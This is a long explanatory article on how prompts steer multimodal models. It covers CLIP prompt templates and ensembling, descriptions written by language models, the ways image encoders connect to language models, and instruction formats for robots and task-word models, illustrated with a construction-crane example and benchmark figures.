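# Prompting multimodal models: how prompts steer predictions across text, images and actions, and how reliable they are

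## What is a prompt, and where does it enter a multimodal model?

A prompt is an input that specifies which task a trained machine-learning model should do. Prompting changes the model's input without changing the model itself. The term comes from work on language models, where a prompt is text, such as a question or a half-finished sentence. A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, like text and images, so its prompt can take other forms, including a question beside a picture, a circle drawn on the picture, or an instruction to a robot.

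A photograph of a construction crane over a building site can serve as the example for all of these. The word "crane" also names a bird, and this ambiguity has caused trouble in practice. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image classifiers, has one class for the machine and another for the bird. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) noticed this in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* when they tried to use ImageNet's class names as text.

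### Basic terms

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data by making simple predictions. Language models learn to predict missing text. Some fill in a hidden word, as in "Dante was born in [Mask] in the year 1265", an example from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), while others predict only the next word. CLIP, the image-text matching model that Radford and colleagues built at OpenAI, learned to predict which text belonged to which image, using 400 million pairs from the internet.

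Pretraining sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Weights are frozen when later work leaves them unchanged. All of a finished model's weights are frozen when a user prompts it, but developers sometimes freeze only part of a model during training. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first training stage that changed only the small module connecting the image-processing part to the language model, leaving both of those parts frozen.

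Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (CLIP's has about 49,000 entries). Similarly, many models cut an image into small square patches and process each patch as a unit. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a token, a sentence or an image, so that similar things lie close together. In CLIP, the crane photograph and the sentence "a construction crane at a building site" should have similar embeddings, because training moved the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. A modality is a kind of data, such as text, image, sound or robot action. Naming the object in the crane photograph is a cross-modal prediction because the input is an image and the output is a word.

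With these terms the definition of a prompt can be exact. Write a model's prediction as

$$P(y \mid x, c;\ \theta)$$

where $x$ is the material (the photograph), $c$ is the prompt, $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y$ is the output. Fine-tuning, the older way to fit a pretrained model to a new task, changes $\theta$ by further training on examples of that task. Prompting keeps $\theta$ and changes $c$. If $c$ is "What machine is this?", an answer like "a tower crane" becomes likely; if $c$ is "What is the weather like?", "overcast" does. The model is the same before and after both questions.

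Papers disagree on whether $x$ is part of the prompt. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of prompting in language models, uses "prompt" for the whole string, including $x$. *A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering on Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Gu, Han and colleagues, 2023) uses it only for what someone adds to $x$. The difference hardly matters for pure text, because everything ends up in one string. The second usage is more convenient when the input includes a photograph, because it separates the photograph from the request about it.

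### From filling blanks to following requests

Early prompts for language models were sentences with a blank for the model to fill in. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of how such models store facts, traces this "cloze" format to a 1953 paper by Taylor. Petroni and colleagues turned facts from databases into cloze sentences and checked how high models ranked the right word among roughly 21,000 candidates, without fine-tuning. On one set of factual questions, BERT-large, a language model with 340 million weights, ranked the right word in its top ten 57.1% of the time, against 63.5% for a supervised system. Wording already mattered in this early work. Petroni and colleagues found that rephrasing the sentence for a fact could improve or worsen the result, and concluded that their scores were a lower bound on what the models had stored.

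The same trick can turn one model to many tasks. Liu and colleagues take the post "I missed the bus today." Add "I felt so" and a blank, and the likely filler is an emotion. Put "English:" before the post and "French:" after it, and the likely filler is a translation. They describe the general procedure in three steps, which carry over to images almost unchanged:

1. A prompt template wraps the material. "I love this movie." becomes "I love this movie. Overall, it was a [blank] movie."
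2. The model scores the permitted answers for the blank, say "excellent", "good", "OK", "bad" and "horrible".
3. A fixed table maps the best-scoring word to a label, so that "excellent" counts as very positive.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described OpenAI's GPT-3, which was given examples of a task as part of the prompt. The paper distinguished a zero-shot prompt, which holds only an instruction, from a one-shot prompt with one worked example and a few-shot prompt with several. For English-to-French translation, a few-shot prompt lists some English phrases with their French versions and ends with an English phrase for the model to translate. GPT-3 could take 2,048 tokens at once, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples. Fine-tuning typically needed thousands of examples and changed the model's weights, while examples in a prompt left the weights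 unchanged. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

GPT-3 did not reliably follow plain requests. A model that has learned to continue web pages may continue a question with more questions, since web pages often do that. The remedy was instruction tuning, which is further training on many examples of instructions with good responses. This training changes the model's weights once, for tasks in general, and users then prompt the model with its weights frozen.

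Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced the name "instruction tuning" in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They took a language model of 137 billion weights and tuned it on 62 existing datasets rewritten as instructions, with ten hand-written templates for each. To test the tuned model, FLAN, on a type of task, they kept every dataset of that type out of the tuning. FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, though that count uses whichever template did best on a separate development set. Tuning on the same tasks without the instructions gave much lower performance on unseen tasks. Where a task already looked like finishing a sentence, instruction tuning helped on only three of seven datasets, presumably because an instruction adds little there. Models of 8 billion weights or fewer got worse at unseen tasks after tuning.

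The second result probably had more to do with that recipe than with small models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tuned GPT-3 on responses that people had written to realistic requests, then trained it further on people's rankings of its outputs. Human raters preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-weight model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and still 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt, so careful prompt-writing recovered only part of what tuning supplied. The comparison somewhat favours InstructGPT because the test requests came from OpenAI customers, many of whom were already using earlier InstructGPT models. Preference is also not the same as accuracy. But the same raters liked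 GPT-3 models tuned on FLAN's collection of academic tasks much less, which suggests that the choice of instructions in the tuning data matters a lot.

### Where a prompt can enter

Gu and colleagues sort vision-language systems into models that match images with text, models that answer in text and models that generate images. The prompt enters each type at a different point. Marks on the image and instructions to robots are two more ways for a prompt to enter.

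CLIP has an image encoder and a separate text encoder, whose outputs share one embedding space. To classify the crane photograph, a user writes one sentence per candidate label, such as "a photo of a construction crane" and "a photo of a crane, a type of bird". The bare label "crane" could mean either the machine or the bird, so users often put labels in a longer template. The text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding, and CLIP predicts the label whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. Radford and colleagues point out that the text encoder is in effect generating the weights of a classifier, which would otherwise have to be learned from labelled photographs. CLIP's own weights stay frozen, and the prompt changes only the text embeddings, not the photograph's embedding.

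In a vision-language model, the prompt enters the language model's context, the sequence of tokens it works from, alongside tokens that represent the image. The model generates its answer from both. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 converts an image into these tokens. Gemma 3 splits an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels on a side. Averaging neighbours reduces the grid to 16 by 16, and a final step converts the resulting 256 vectors to the width of the language model's own embeddings. The image therefore takes up 256 places in the context, and a short question adds perhaps ten. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), image vectors in Qwen2.5-VL also go into the context "like the embedding of any other token".

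The model then generates its answer one token at a time:

$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid v, c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}, v, c)$$

Here $v$ is the set of image tokens, $c$ the question and $t_i$ the $i$-th token of the answer. Vo (2026) points out in the introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* that visual tokens and prompts both act here as conditions that shift the probability of the next token. The formula doesn't specify how much weight each condition gets.

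Some models feed image features into the language model's layers, either instead of or in addition to placing image tokens alongside the text. Flamingo, a 2022 DeepMind model, has extra layers through which the language model draws on image features, which Vo calls more expressive than simply inserting them into the text sequence. Qwen3-VL places image tokens in the context and also adds further image features directly inside the first three layers of the language model. Newer models also tend to be trained on images earlier. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), Qwen3.5 was trained on a mix of text, images and video, whereas older designs attached vision to an already trained language model.

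**The conditioning signal of an image generator.** With a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, the image is the output instead of the input. The user writes a description, such as "a construction crane over a building site, overcast sky". A text encoder turns it into embeddings, which the generator uses at each step as it turns random noise into a picture. These embeddings are the conditioning signal, the input that makes some pictures more probable than others. There is no $x$ here, only $c$, so the model's learned tendencies and chance determine whatever the description leaves out. For example, "a crane by the river" could produce a picture of either a machine or a bird.

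A prompt can also enter through **the pixels of the image**. A user who wants to know about the crane's hook can draw a red circle around it before giving the model the photograph, and the circle is then a visual prompt. *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a function applied to the image before a frozen encoder processes it. The paper puts the points, boxes and masks used with Segment Anything, a Meta model that outlines objects, in the same family. A click on the crane's arm should return the outline of the arm, or perhaps of the whole crane, because a click is ambiguous. The grouping is a little loose, since Segment Anything receives the click as coordinates alongside the image rather than as a change to its pixels. The paper also covers prompts made of numbers learned in training, which are called soft prompts when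 they sit among the model's embeddings.

**The instruction channel of a robot model.** Suppose the photograph is a print lying on a desk next to a picture of the bird, in front of a robot arm, and someone types "put the picture of the construction crane in the tray". A vision-language-action model turns this into movement. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of the field, write such a model as

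$$\pi(A_t \mid I_t, \ell_t, q_t)$$

where $I_t$ are the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ is the instruction, $q_t$ is the state of the robot's own joints and $A_t$ is a short run of upcoming actions. RT-2, the first model of this kind, expressed the actions as text tokens, so that a movement came out of the network much as a word would. In the usual set-up, which *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) spells out, the instruction stays the same from the first step to the last while the camera images keep changing.

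Later robot models accept prompts other than one fixed sentence. Kadam and Parsa describe Hi Robot, which accepts corrections from a user while it works, and π0.7, which can take a subgoal image, a picture of how the scene should look a little later. For the print on the desk, the subgoal image would show the tray with the crane in it.

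## How does a sentence turn an image matcher into a classifier?

CLIP only scores how well a text fits an image, and a user turns it into a classifier by choosing the texts. Radford and colleagues first trained a network to write each image's caption, a design closer to today's vision-language models. It learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted the caption's words without their order. People describe pictures in so many ways that the exact words are hard to predict. Training a model to match whole texts to images was about four times more efficient than predicting the unordered words.

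### Training on matching pairs

CLIP's two encoders turn an image $I$ and a text $T$ into embeddings $f(I)$ and $g(T)$ of the same length. The score is their cosine similarity:

$$s(I,T)=\frac{f(I)\cdot g(T)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert\,\lVert g(T)\rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Radford and colleagues trained both encoders together on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. Within a batch, CLIP scores every image against every text, which gives about a billion scores, and only 32,768 of them belong to true pairs. Training raises those and lowers the rest, which is why the method is known as contrastive. With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, and $N$ for the batch size, the quantity that training reduces is

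$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\tau s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\tau s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the right text for image $i$, and the second is the probability it gives to the right image for text $i$. The temperature, $\tau$, magnifies the small differences between cosines. CLIP learned it along with the weights, starting from about 14. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable.

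Each batch therefore works like a classification test with 32,768 classes, each with one example and a written description instead of a name. New labels can work without further training because a user who writes a sentence for each one gives CLIP nearly the same task it was trained on, with fewer texts to choose from.

### From scores to a label

For labels with sentences $T_1,\dots,T_K$, the probability of label $k$ is

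$$P(k\mid I)=\frac{e^{\tau s(I,T_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\tau s(I,T_j)}}$$

This step, which turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1, is a softmax.

The photograph of the construction crane might have cosines of 0.27 with "a photo of a construction crane", 0.25 with "a photo of a crane, a type of bird" and 0.22 with "a photo of a lighthouse" (these values are invented but realistic). Multiplying by a scale of 100 gives scores of 27, 25 and 22, which the softmax converts to 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. Without the scale, it would give roughly 34%, 33% and 32%. The scale changes how confident the prediction looks but not the ranking of the sentences.

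Suppose the user shortens the bird's sentence to "a photo of a crane". The new sentence also fits the machine, so its cosine with the photograph might rise by 0.03, to 0.28. The bird then gets 73.0% and the machine 26.8%, so the answer changes to the wrong label even though the machine's sentence is the same as before. Changing the wording can only redistribute probability among the listed labels. If the photograph showed a dog, CLIP would still choose one of the two cranes or the lighthouse.

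The formula also shows how the text encoder generates a classifier's weights. An ordinary linear classifier stores one list of weights per class, multiplies each list with the image's features and picks the class with the largest result. CLIP's text embeddings, scaled to length 1, replace these stored weights. The user computes them once and can reuse them for any number of images.

Averaged over 20 datasets, these generated weights matched a linear classifier trained on four labelled images per class with the same image features. On ImageNet, they matched one trained on 16 per class. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, as good as ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on the dataset's 1.28 million labelled images. Sentences probably work this well because they name the concept directly, whereas a single example photograph contains many things the label could refer to.

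### Templates and averages of templates

Most classification datasets store labels as numbers, with a separate list of names that nobody wrote for a text encoder. Some of these names are ambiguous. In a dataset of pets, "boxer" is a breed of dog, but the word could also mean an athlete. Another problem is that the texts in CLIP's training data were usually sentences about the picture and seldom single words. The template "A photo of a {label}." brings the label closer to that form. Radford and colleagues also adapted the template to the dataset. "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet." helped with labels like "boxer", and "a satellite photo of a {label}." helped with aerial images. For reading text in images, putting quotation marks around the candidate words improved accuracy.

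Prompt ensembling builds each label's weights from several templates. For ImageNet, CLIP used 80, including "a bad photo of a {label}", "a sculpture of a {label}" and "a {label} in a video game". The text encoder embeds each label's 80 sentences, and the mean of those embeddings, rescaled to length 1, becomes the label's weights. Because the user can store the mean, classifying an image takes no more computation than with one template.

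On ImageNet, the single template raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over bare class names, and averaging 80 templates added another 3.5. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*, report a different split for ViT-B/16, a mid-sized version of CLIP: 64.18% with bare names, 66.92% with the template and 68.57% with all 80. Here the template adds 2.74 points and averaging adds only 1.65. The totals are close (4.8 and 4.4 points), so a total gain of four or five points from wording is better supported than either split. Over 36 datasets, Radford and colleagues found an average gain of almost five points, about as much as they got from four times the computing power.

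Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cluster-Aware Prompt Ensemble Learning for Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, object to averaging sentence embeddings because CLIP's embeddings of one class form several clusters, and the mean of many sentences can land between them. The clusters depend partly on background, so photographs of some large dog breeds beside water, for instance, sit together. Chen, Yu and colleagues therefore average the scores instead of the embeddings. With equal weights, this is almost the same calculation, because the mean of several dot products is the dot product with the mean embedding. Their gain probably comes mostly from the rest of their method, which trains the text-derived weights on a few labelled images per class.

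### Descriptions written by a language model

A template has to suit every label, so it can't mention that a tree frog has large eyes. *What does a platypus look like?* (Pratt, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduced CuPL, which asks GPT-3 questions like the one in the title about each class and uses the answers as CLIP's prompts. For ImageNet, five questions with ten answers each gave 50 sentences per class, which CuPL averages in the usual way.

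With a large CLIP model, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.54% with the 80 templates to 76.69% with GPT-3's descriptions. Accuracy improved on all 15 datasets in the comparison, with the largest gain on a collection of textures, from 55.20% to 61.70%. Most of the gains were small, with a median of 0.59 points. When Pratt and colleagues used the same three general questions for every dataset, accuracy fell on two datasets, including a drop of 2.14 points on satellite images. The questions also need careful wording, since GPT-3 has to be told that it is describing a "pet boxer".

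Other prompts describe the circumstances of the picture. *PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) altered ImageNet photographs in 13 ways, such as turning them upside down or blurring them, and stated the alteration in the prompt, as in "a photo of a dog, upside-down". A correct statement raised accuracy by 1.16 points on average, compared with 0.57 for a false one ("upright") and 0.64 for a string of random characters. So roughly half of the benefit didn't depend on what the added text meant.

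In ordinary use, nobody supplies a correct description of the circumstances, so PerceptionCLIP first uses CLIP to estimate them, then combines the class predictions for each possibility, weighted by how likely it is. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, prompts built from the two most useful kinds of context reached 68.52% accuracy, compared with 68.32% for the 80 templates. An and colleagues suggest that ordinary ensembling works because its templates cover some of these circumstances by accident. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain the results with random characters.

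### Random words

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, examined the random-text effect directly. They started from a method by Menon and Vondrick, which resembles CuPL. In that method, GPT-3 lists visual features of each class, each feature goes into its own sentence, such as "waffle, which has a round shape", and CLIP's scores for these sentences are averaged. Roth and colleagues replaced the features with random words ("foot loud") and random characters ("jmhj, !J#m"), 30 per class, and called the result WaffleCLIP. They also tried several ways of mixing up the real features. The accuracies below are averages over eight datasets with ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models.

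| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's features for that class | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| One random set of GPT-3 features, the same for every class | 58.16% |
| GPT-3's features for that class, with the words shuffled | 57.55% |
| GPT-3's features for a different class | 55.03% |

The simplest explanation for why averaging helps is that the phrasing of any one sentence shifts its embedding slightly away from the centre of the class. Thirty variants share the class name but differ in phrasing, so their shifts partly cancel in the average. The variation seems to need to pass through the text encoder, since adding random noise to the finished embeddings gave no improvement.

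In the last row, however, features belonging to another class lowered accuracy below that of the plain template, so CLIP's scores do depend on what the descriptions mean. The correct features added nothing beyond what random text supplied. On two other CLIP models, the correct features beat random text by 0.2 and 0.6 points.

The result also doesn't necessarily apply to CuPL. On ImageNet, CuPL used only 50 sentences and beat an average of 80 templates, so its advantage can't come from having more variants. In the same comparison by Pratt and colleagues, Menon and Vondrick's features scored 75.00%, slightly below the templates.

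Adding what a dataset's labels have in common to the prompt clearly helped. Roth and colleagues had GPT-3 name this shared category and put it into a single sentence, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle." Average accuracy rose from 57.34% to 58.96%, a larger gain than the lists of features gave, and accuracy on satellite images rose from 40.78% to 48.86%. Averaging can't explain the gain, because each class had only one sentence. The method is the same as adding "a type of pet", and it works best where labels are ambiguous or vague, like "Industrial" for a satellite photograph.

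*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) later tested what the descriptions contribute without the class name. Adding Menon and Vondrick's descriptions to the class names raised a small CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet from 55.3% to 59.5%. The descriptions alone reached only 15.5%. That is still far above the 0.1% expected by chance, so they carry some information, but most of the accuracy depends on the class name. Gare and colleagues blame the fact that GPT-3 writes the descriptions from the name alone. For example, GPT-3 describes strawberries as red, which doesn't fit the colourless drawings in one of their test sets.

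They instead selected features by how well the features matched labelled images. With the class name still left out of the prompt, five features per class reached 23.8%, and a long weighted list chosen with 16 images per class reached 45.5%. When the class name was put back, the advantage over GPT-3's features shrank to about one percentage point at best.

Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, used a fairer test, in which the class name appears in only one sentence, so the other sentences can't benefit from it. GPT-3's features then added almost nothing to plain CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet (61.99% against 61.87%) or on a set of 200 bird species (51.79% against 51.69%). Features chosen using reference images reached 62.57% on ImageNet and 53.80% on the birds. Descriptions can therefore help through their meaning, particularly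 for classes that look alike, but they have to be checked against images first. Most of the gain from unchecked feature lists comes from averaging.

### Classes that prompts leave badly served

An average over 1,000 classes can hide some that almost never come out right. With bare class names, Shao and colleagues found ten ImageNet classes that ViT-B/16 never identified correctly. They reran the usual prompts and reported the average accuracy of the ten worst classes next to the overall figure. (The worst ten can be different classes for each prompt.)

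| Prompt | ViT-B/16, all classes | ViT-B/16, worst ten | ViT-L/14, all classes | ViT-L/14, worst ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 64.06% | 0.0% | 71.57% | 0.6% |
| "A photo of a {label}." | 66.75% | 3.2% | 73.47% | 2.8% |
| 80 templates | 68.22% | 1.2% | 75.35% | 3.2% |
| Shao and colleagues' method | 67.66% | 5.2% | 74.99% | 5.2% |

On the smaller model, going from one template to 80 improved the overall result but made the worst classes worse. The larger model didn't show this tradeoff, and neither did the average across 11 other datasets, where ensembling raised accuracy on the single worst class from 5.84% to 10.06%. Shao and colleagues' method identifies classes whose sentences are easy to confuse, uses GPT-3 to describe only those classes, and gives more weight to templates that keep them apart. Describing every class helped the worst ones less. Even with this method, accuracy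 on the ten worst classes is about 5%.

Some errors come from the labels themselves. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "projectile" and "missile". Liang and Davis removed one class from each pair before testing in *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025). Very similar classes are also hard to separate with descriptions. On a dataset of car models, using features written by GPT-3 lowered accuracy from 58.54% to 57.08%. Roth and colleagues suspect that generic features shared by several BMWs made their embeddings more similar.

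In other cases CLIP did not learn the task well. Radford and colleagues list classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in tissue samples, counting objects, recognising German traffic signs and estimating the distance to the nearest car. Better wording produced the eight-point gain on satellite images described above, but more than half of the answers were still wrong. CLIP also performs poorly when a prompt contains "not", and text in the picture can cause wrong answers.

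A model can recognize a class well overall and still fail when that class appears in an unusual setting. An and colleagues had CLIP sort birds into land birds and water birds, using images where the background usually indicates the answer. Their largest model was 90.55% accurate on average, but only 44.64% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background. Prompts that mentioned a range of backgrounds raised that figure to 61.12% but lowered average accuracy by almost three points. With ViT-B/16, prompts that offered only "on land" and "on water" lowered accuracy on the worst combination from 26.79% to 16.07%, which would have been difficult to predict from the wording.

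Liang and Davis have the more modest goal of making the remaining errors less serious. They use a tree of categories to decide which comparisons a language model should describe, such as how a cleaver differs from a letter opener. They measure how serious an error is by how far the wrong answer lies from the right one in the tree. Their prompts gave the smallest average distance on all five datasets they tried, and their accuracy was either the best or within 0.1 points of the best. The category also keeps the language model from misinterpreting some class names, such as "hay", which it had sometimes taken for the greeting "hey".

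### Templates in newer models

Prompts have changed much less since 2021 than the image-text matchers they are used with. *Clipstral* (2026) presents a new model that handles images, video and text in several languages, and tests it on ImageNet with the same 80 templates, averaged the same way. Descriptions have improved somewhat as the language models that write them have improved. In *microCLIP* (2025), GPT-4o's descriptions gave higher average accuracy than GPT-3's, with a gain of 3.12 points on a dataset of flowers.

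Templates from earlier work can give a new model a misleading score. *Hyper3-CLIP* (2026) reports an average of 3.26% on three datasets of food, birds and flowers with inherited templates such as "food porn : {label}." and "bird pics : {label}." With CLIP-style "photo" templates, the same model scored 42.11%. Changing the templates on those three datasets alone raised its average over 16 datasets from 40.55% to 47.84%, which could easily change its place in a ranking. Two older models in the comparison also did better with the photo templates, though the difference was extreme for the new model.

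The choice of template also affects results for medical images and audio. *MedP-CLIP* (2026) found that single templates gave inconsistent results on medical images and that averaging across templates was steadier, although the best single template sometimes beat the average. *Leveraging Prediction Entropy for Automatic Prompt Weighting in Zero-Shot Audio-Language Classification* (2026) tested 35 templates on models that match sounds with text, and accuracy varied substantially with the template on all five datasets. Its method gives more weight to templates that produce confident predictions and needs no labelled examples.

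The largest differences come from changing the language of the prompt. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) tested CLIP on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with the labels and template translated. Accuracy was 88.97% in English, 85.97% in French and 33.73% in Chinese. In Swahili it was 9.11%, slightly below the 10% expected from random guessing.

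## How do models that answer in text take instructions about an image?

CLIP can rank sentences that a user supplies but can't write its own, so answering how many cranes stand over the building site requires a model that generates text. A language model's layers process embeddings, which can come from images as well as words, but part of the system has to learn to convert the photograph into embeddings that the language model can use.

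### Three ways to connect an image to a language model

Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, added an image encoder to a language model with 7 billion weights. In their system, Frozen, the encoder turns an image into two embeddings, which go in front of the text like two extra words. They trained the encoder on about three million captioned images and left the language model's weights unchanged. The error in each predicted word passes back through the language model to the encoder, which learns to produce embeddings that make the language model likely to write the right caption.

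Frozen could then answer questions about images, although it had trained only on captions. Given a picture of an aeroplane and the question "who invented this?", it could name the Wright brothers. The captions contained no personal names, so the answer must have come from the language model's earlier training on text. On VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, Frozen answered 29.5% correctly. A version trained with every image blacked out still reached 26.2%, so the images added only about three points. Training the language model's weights along with the encoder lowered accuracy to 24.0%. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attribute this drop to the small amount of caption data compared with the text the language model had learned from.

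Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, also froze the language model, which had 70 billion weights in the largest version, but they kept the image out of the text sequence. One module reduces each image to 64 vectors. Flamingo's extra layers sit between the language model's existing ones and use cross-attention, in which each text position draws on the image vectors most relevant to it. If $h$ is the state at a text position and $V$ the image vectors, the cross-attention step computes

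$$h' = h + \tanh(\alpha)\,\mathrm{CrossAttention}(h, V)$$

The number $\alpha$ starts at 0, where $\tanh(\alpha)$ is also 0, so the untrained layers add nothing and the model writes exactly as it did without them. Training then adjusts $\alpha$ so that the image contributes as much as improves the model's predictions. Because $h$ depends on the text so far, a question about the crane's hook can use different image vectors from a question about the weather.

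In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) went back to putting the image into the sequence. Their model, LLaVA, multiplies the grid of features $Z$ from CLIP's image encoder by a matrix $W$, which gives one embedding for each patch instead of Frozen's two for the whole picture. They first trained only $W$, on 595,000 captioned images. Then they trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 instructions with responses.

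Instructions about images were scarce, so Liu, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write them. The version they used accepted only text, so they gave it captions and the coordinates of objects in each image. From these it wrote conversations, long descriptions and reasoning questions as if it had seen the image. Its responses could therefore be no more accurate than the captions and coordinates.

In LLaVA's training data, the first question comes before or after the image at random. The order matters because each position in this kind of language model can draw only on earlier positions. The question can therefore change how the layers process the image's vectors only if it comes first.

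### What current models use

The survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes LLaVA's arrangement of encoder, connector and language model as standard, and lists CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT as the most popular encoders. Qwen3-VL uses a SigLIP-2 encoder, and its connector is a small network that merges each 2 by 2 block of features into one token. The Qwen Team first trained only the connector, then trained all three parts together on more than two trillion tokens. In most of the Google DeepMind models described in the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the encoder stays frozen while the language model trains, the reverse of what Frozen did.

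*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) tested Frozen's approach at a much larger scale. It connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion weights, and trained only a 50-million-weight connector. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images, the combined model scored 42.3% without the images and 56.8% with them. The largest Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion weights, scores 76.9%, though under different test conditions. Weaker language ability is unlikely to explain the gap, because people rate GLM-5.2's text answers slightly above that Gemma model's. Gemma probably scores higher because its language model was itself trained on images.

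Lee and colleagues also examined what the language model receives. For a photograph of a dog on grass, a simple classifier could tell dog patches from grass patches almost perfectly using the connector's output alone, and GLM-5.2's 78 layers hardly improved on that. But the image vectors didn't resemble text vectors at first. The cosine similarity between the average image token and the average text token was 0.02 at the input and rose to 0.91 by layer 77.

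Some newer models have no separate image encoder. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) names Fuyu, from 2023, as an early example. The 12-billion-weight Gemma 4 model replaces an encoder of 550 million weights with a single matrix of 35 million, applied directly to patches of 48 by 48 pixels. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained matching models with and without an encoder. The models without one needed more computation to reach the same error on data with images, but the gap shrank as the models grew. By extending this trend, they predict the gap will close at around $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, about a thousandth of their estimate for Kimi K2.5, a recent large model. They expect that closing it for captioning and for reading text in images will take much more computation.

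### One request from start to finish

Suppose the photograph of the construction site is 1,600 by 1,200 pixels, and someone asks a Gemma 4 model with an encoder, "How many cranes are in this picture?"

1. Software arranges the conversation into turns. A system turn comes first. It holds the developer's standing instructions, such as "Answer briefly", and a special marker there switches on written reasoning. The user's turn follows with the image and the question, and then a marker opens the model's turn.
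2. The software shrinks the photograph to fit a limit on image tokens, which can be 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120. With a limit of 280, the new size is 912 by 672 pixels.
3. The encoder processes this as 2,394 patches, each 16 pixels on a side. Pooling every 3 by 3 block leaves 266 vectors, which take their place among the embeddings of the text.
4. The language model generates its reasoning, if the marker is there, then an answer such as "Three", then a marker that ends the turn.

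The limit in the second step matters most for small details. On InfographicVQA, a benchmark of questions about text-heavy graphics, lowering the limit from 1,120 to 280 tokens cut the 31-billion-weight model's score from 92.0 to 82.8 and the score of the model without an encoder from 88.4 to 58.7. If shrinking the picture has made the lettering on the crane's cab unreadable, rephrasing the question won't help the model read it.

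The kind of output a model gives for a photograph depends on the request. "Describe this picture in one sentence" produces a caption. If the model has learned to give coordinates, asking for the position of the hook produces four numbers. Qwen3-VL writes them as text on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Suppose the photograph is 1,600 pixels wide and 1,200 high, and the hook lies between pixels 1,120 and 1,200 from the left and between 300 and 420 from the top. Its bounding box then runs from 700 to 750 across and from 250 to 350 down. The Qwen Team trained the model to count by giving the number directly, drawing a box around each object, or marking each one with a point. A user who wants to check the count can ask for the boxes too.

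A photograph may not show the answer to a question such as "Who owns this crane?" The user can add "If the photograph doesn't show it, say so", but training also affects how readily a model declines to answer. LLaVA's training conversations included only questions with definite answers, so they gave it few examples of declining. The Gemma Team added training examples that encourage hedging and refusal, and found that they improved factual accuracy without making the model worse on other measures.

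### Fixed task words

Some models expect a code word instead of a sentence. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *PaliGemma*, trained a model of just under 3 billion weights on prompts that each begin with a fixed word for the task. For the construction site, they would look like this:

| Prompt | Output |
|---|---|
| caption en | A caption in English |
| ocr | The text visible in the picture |
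| answer en how many cranes? | A short answer |
| detect crane | The position of each crane |
| segment crane | The outline of each crane |
| question en three | A question to which "three" is the answer |

The separate words keep the tasks from interfering with each other during training, since one picture can have many correct outputs. PaliGemma has extra tokens for positions, which stand for 1,024 steps along each side of the image. Prompts can also include these tokens, so a user can write "caption" followed by the coordinates of a box to request a description of what is inside it.

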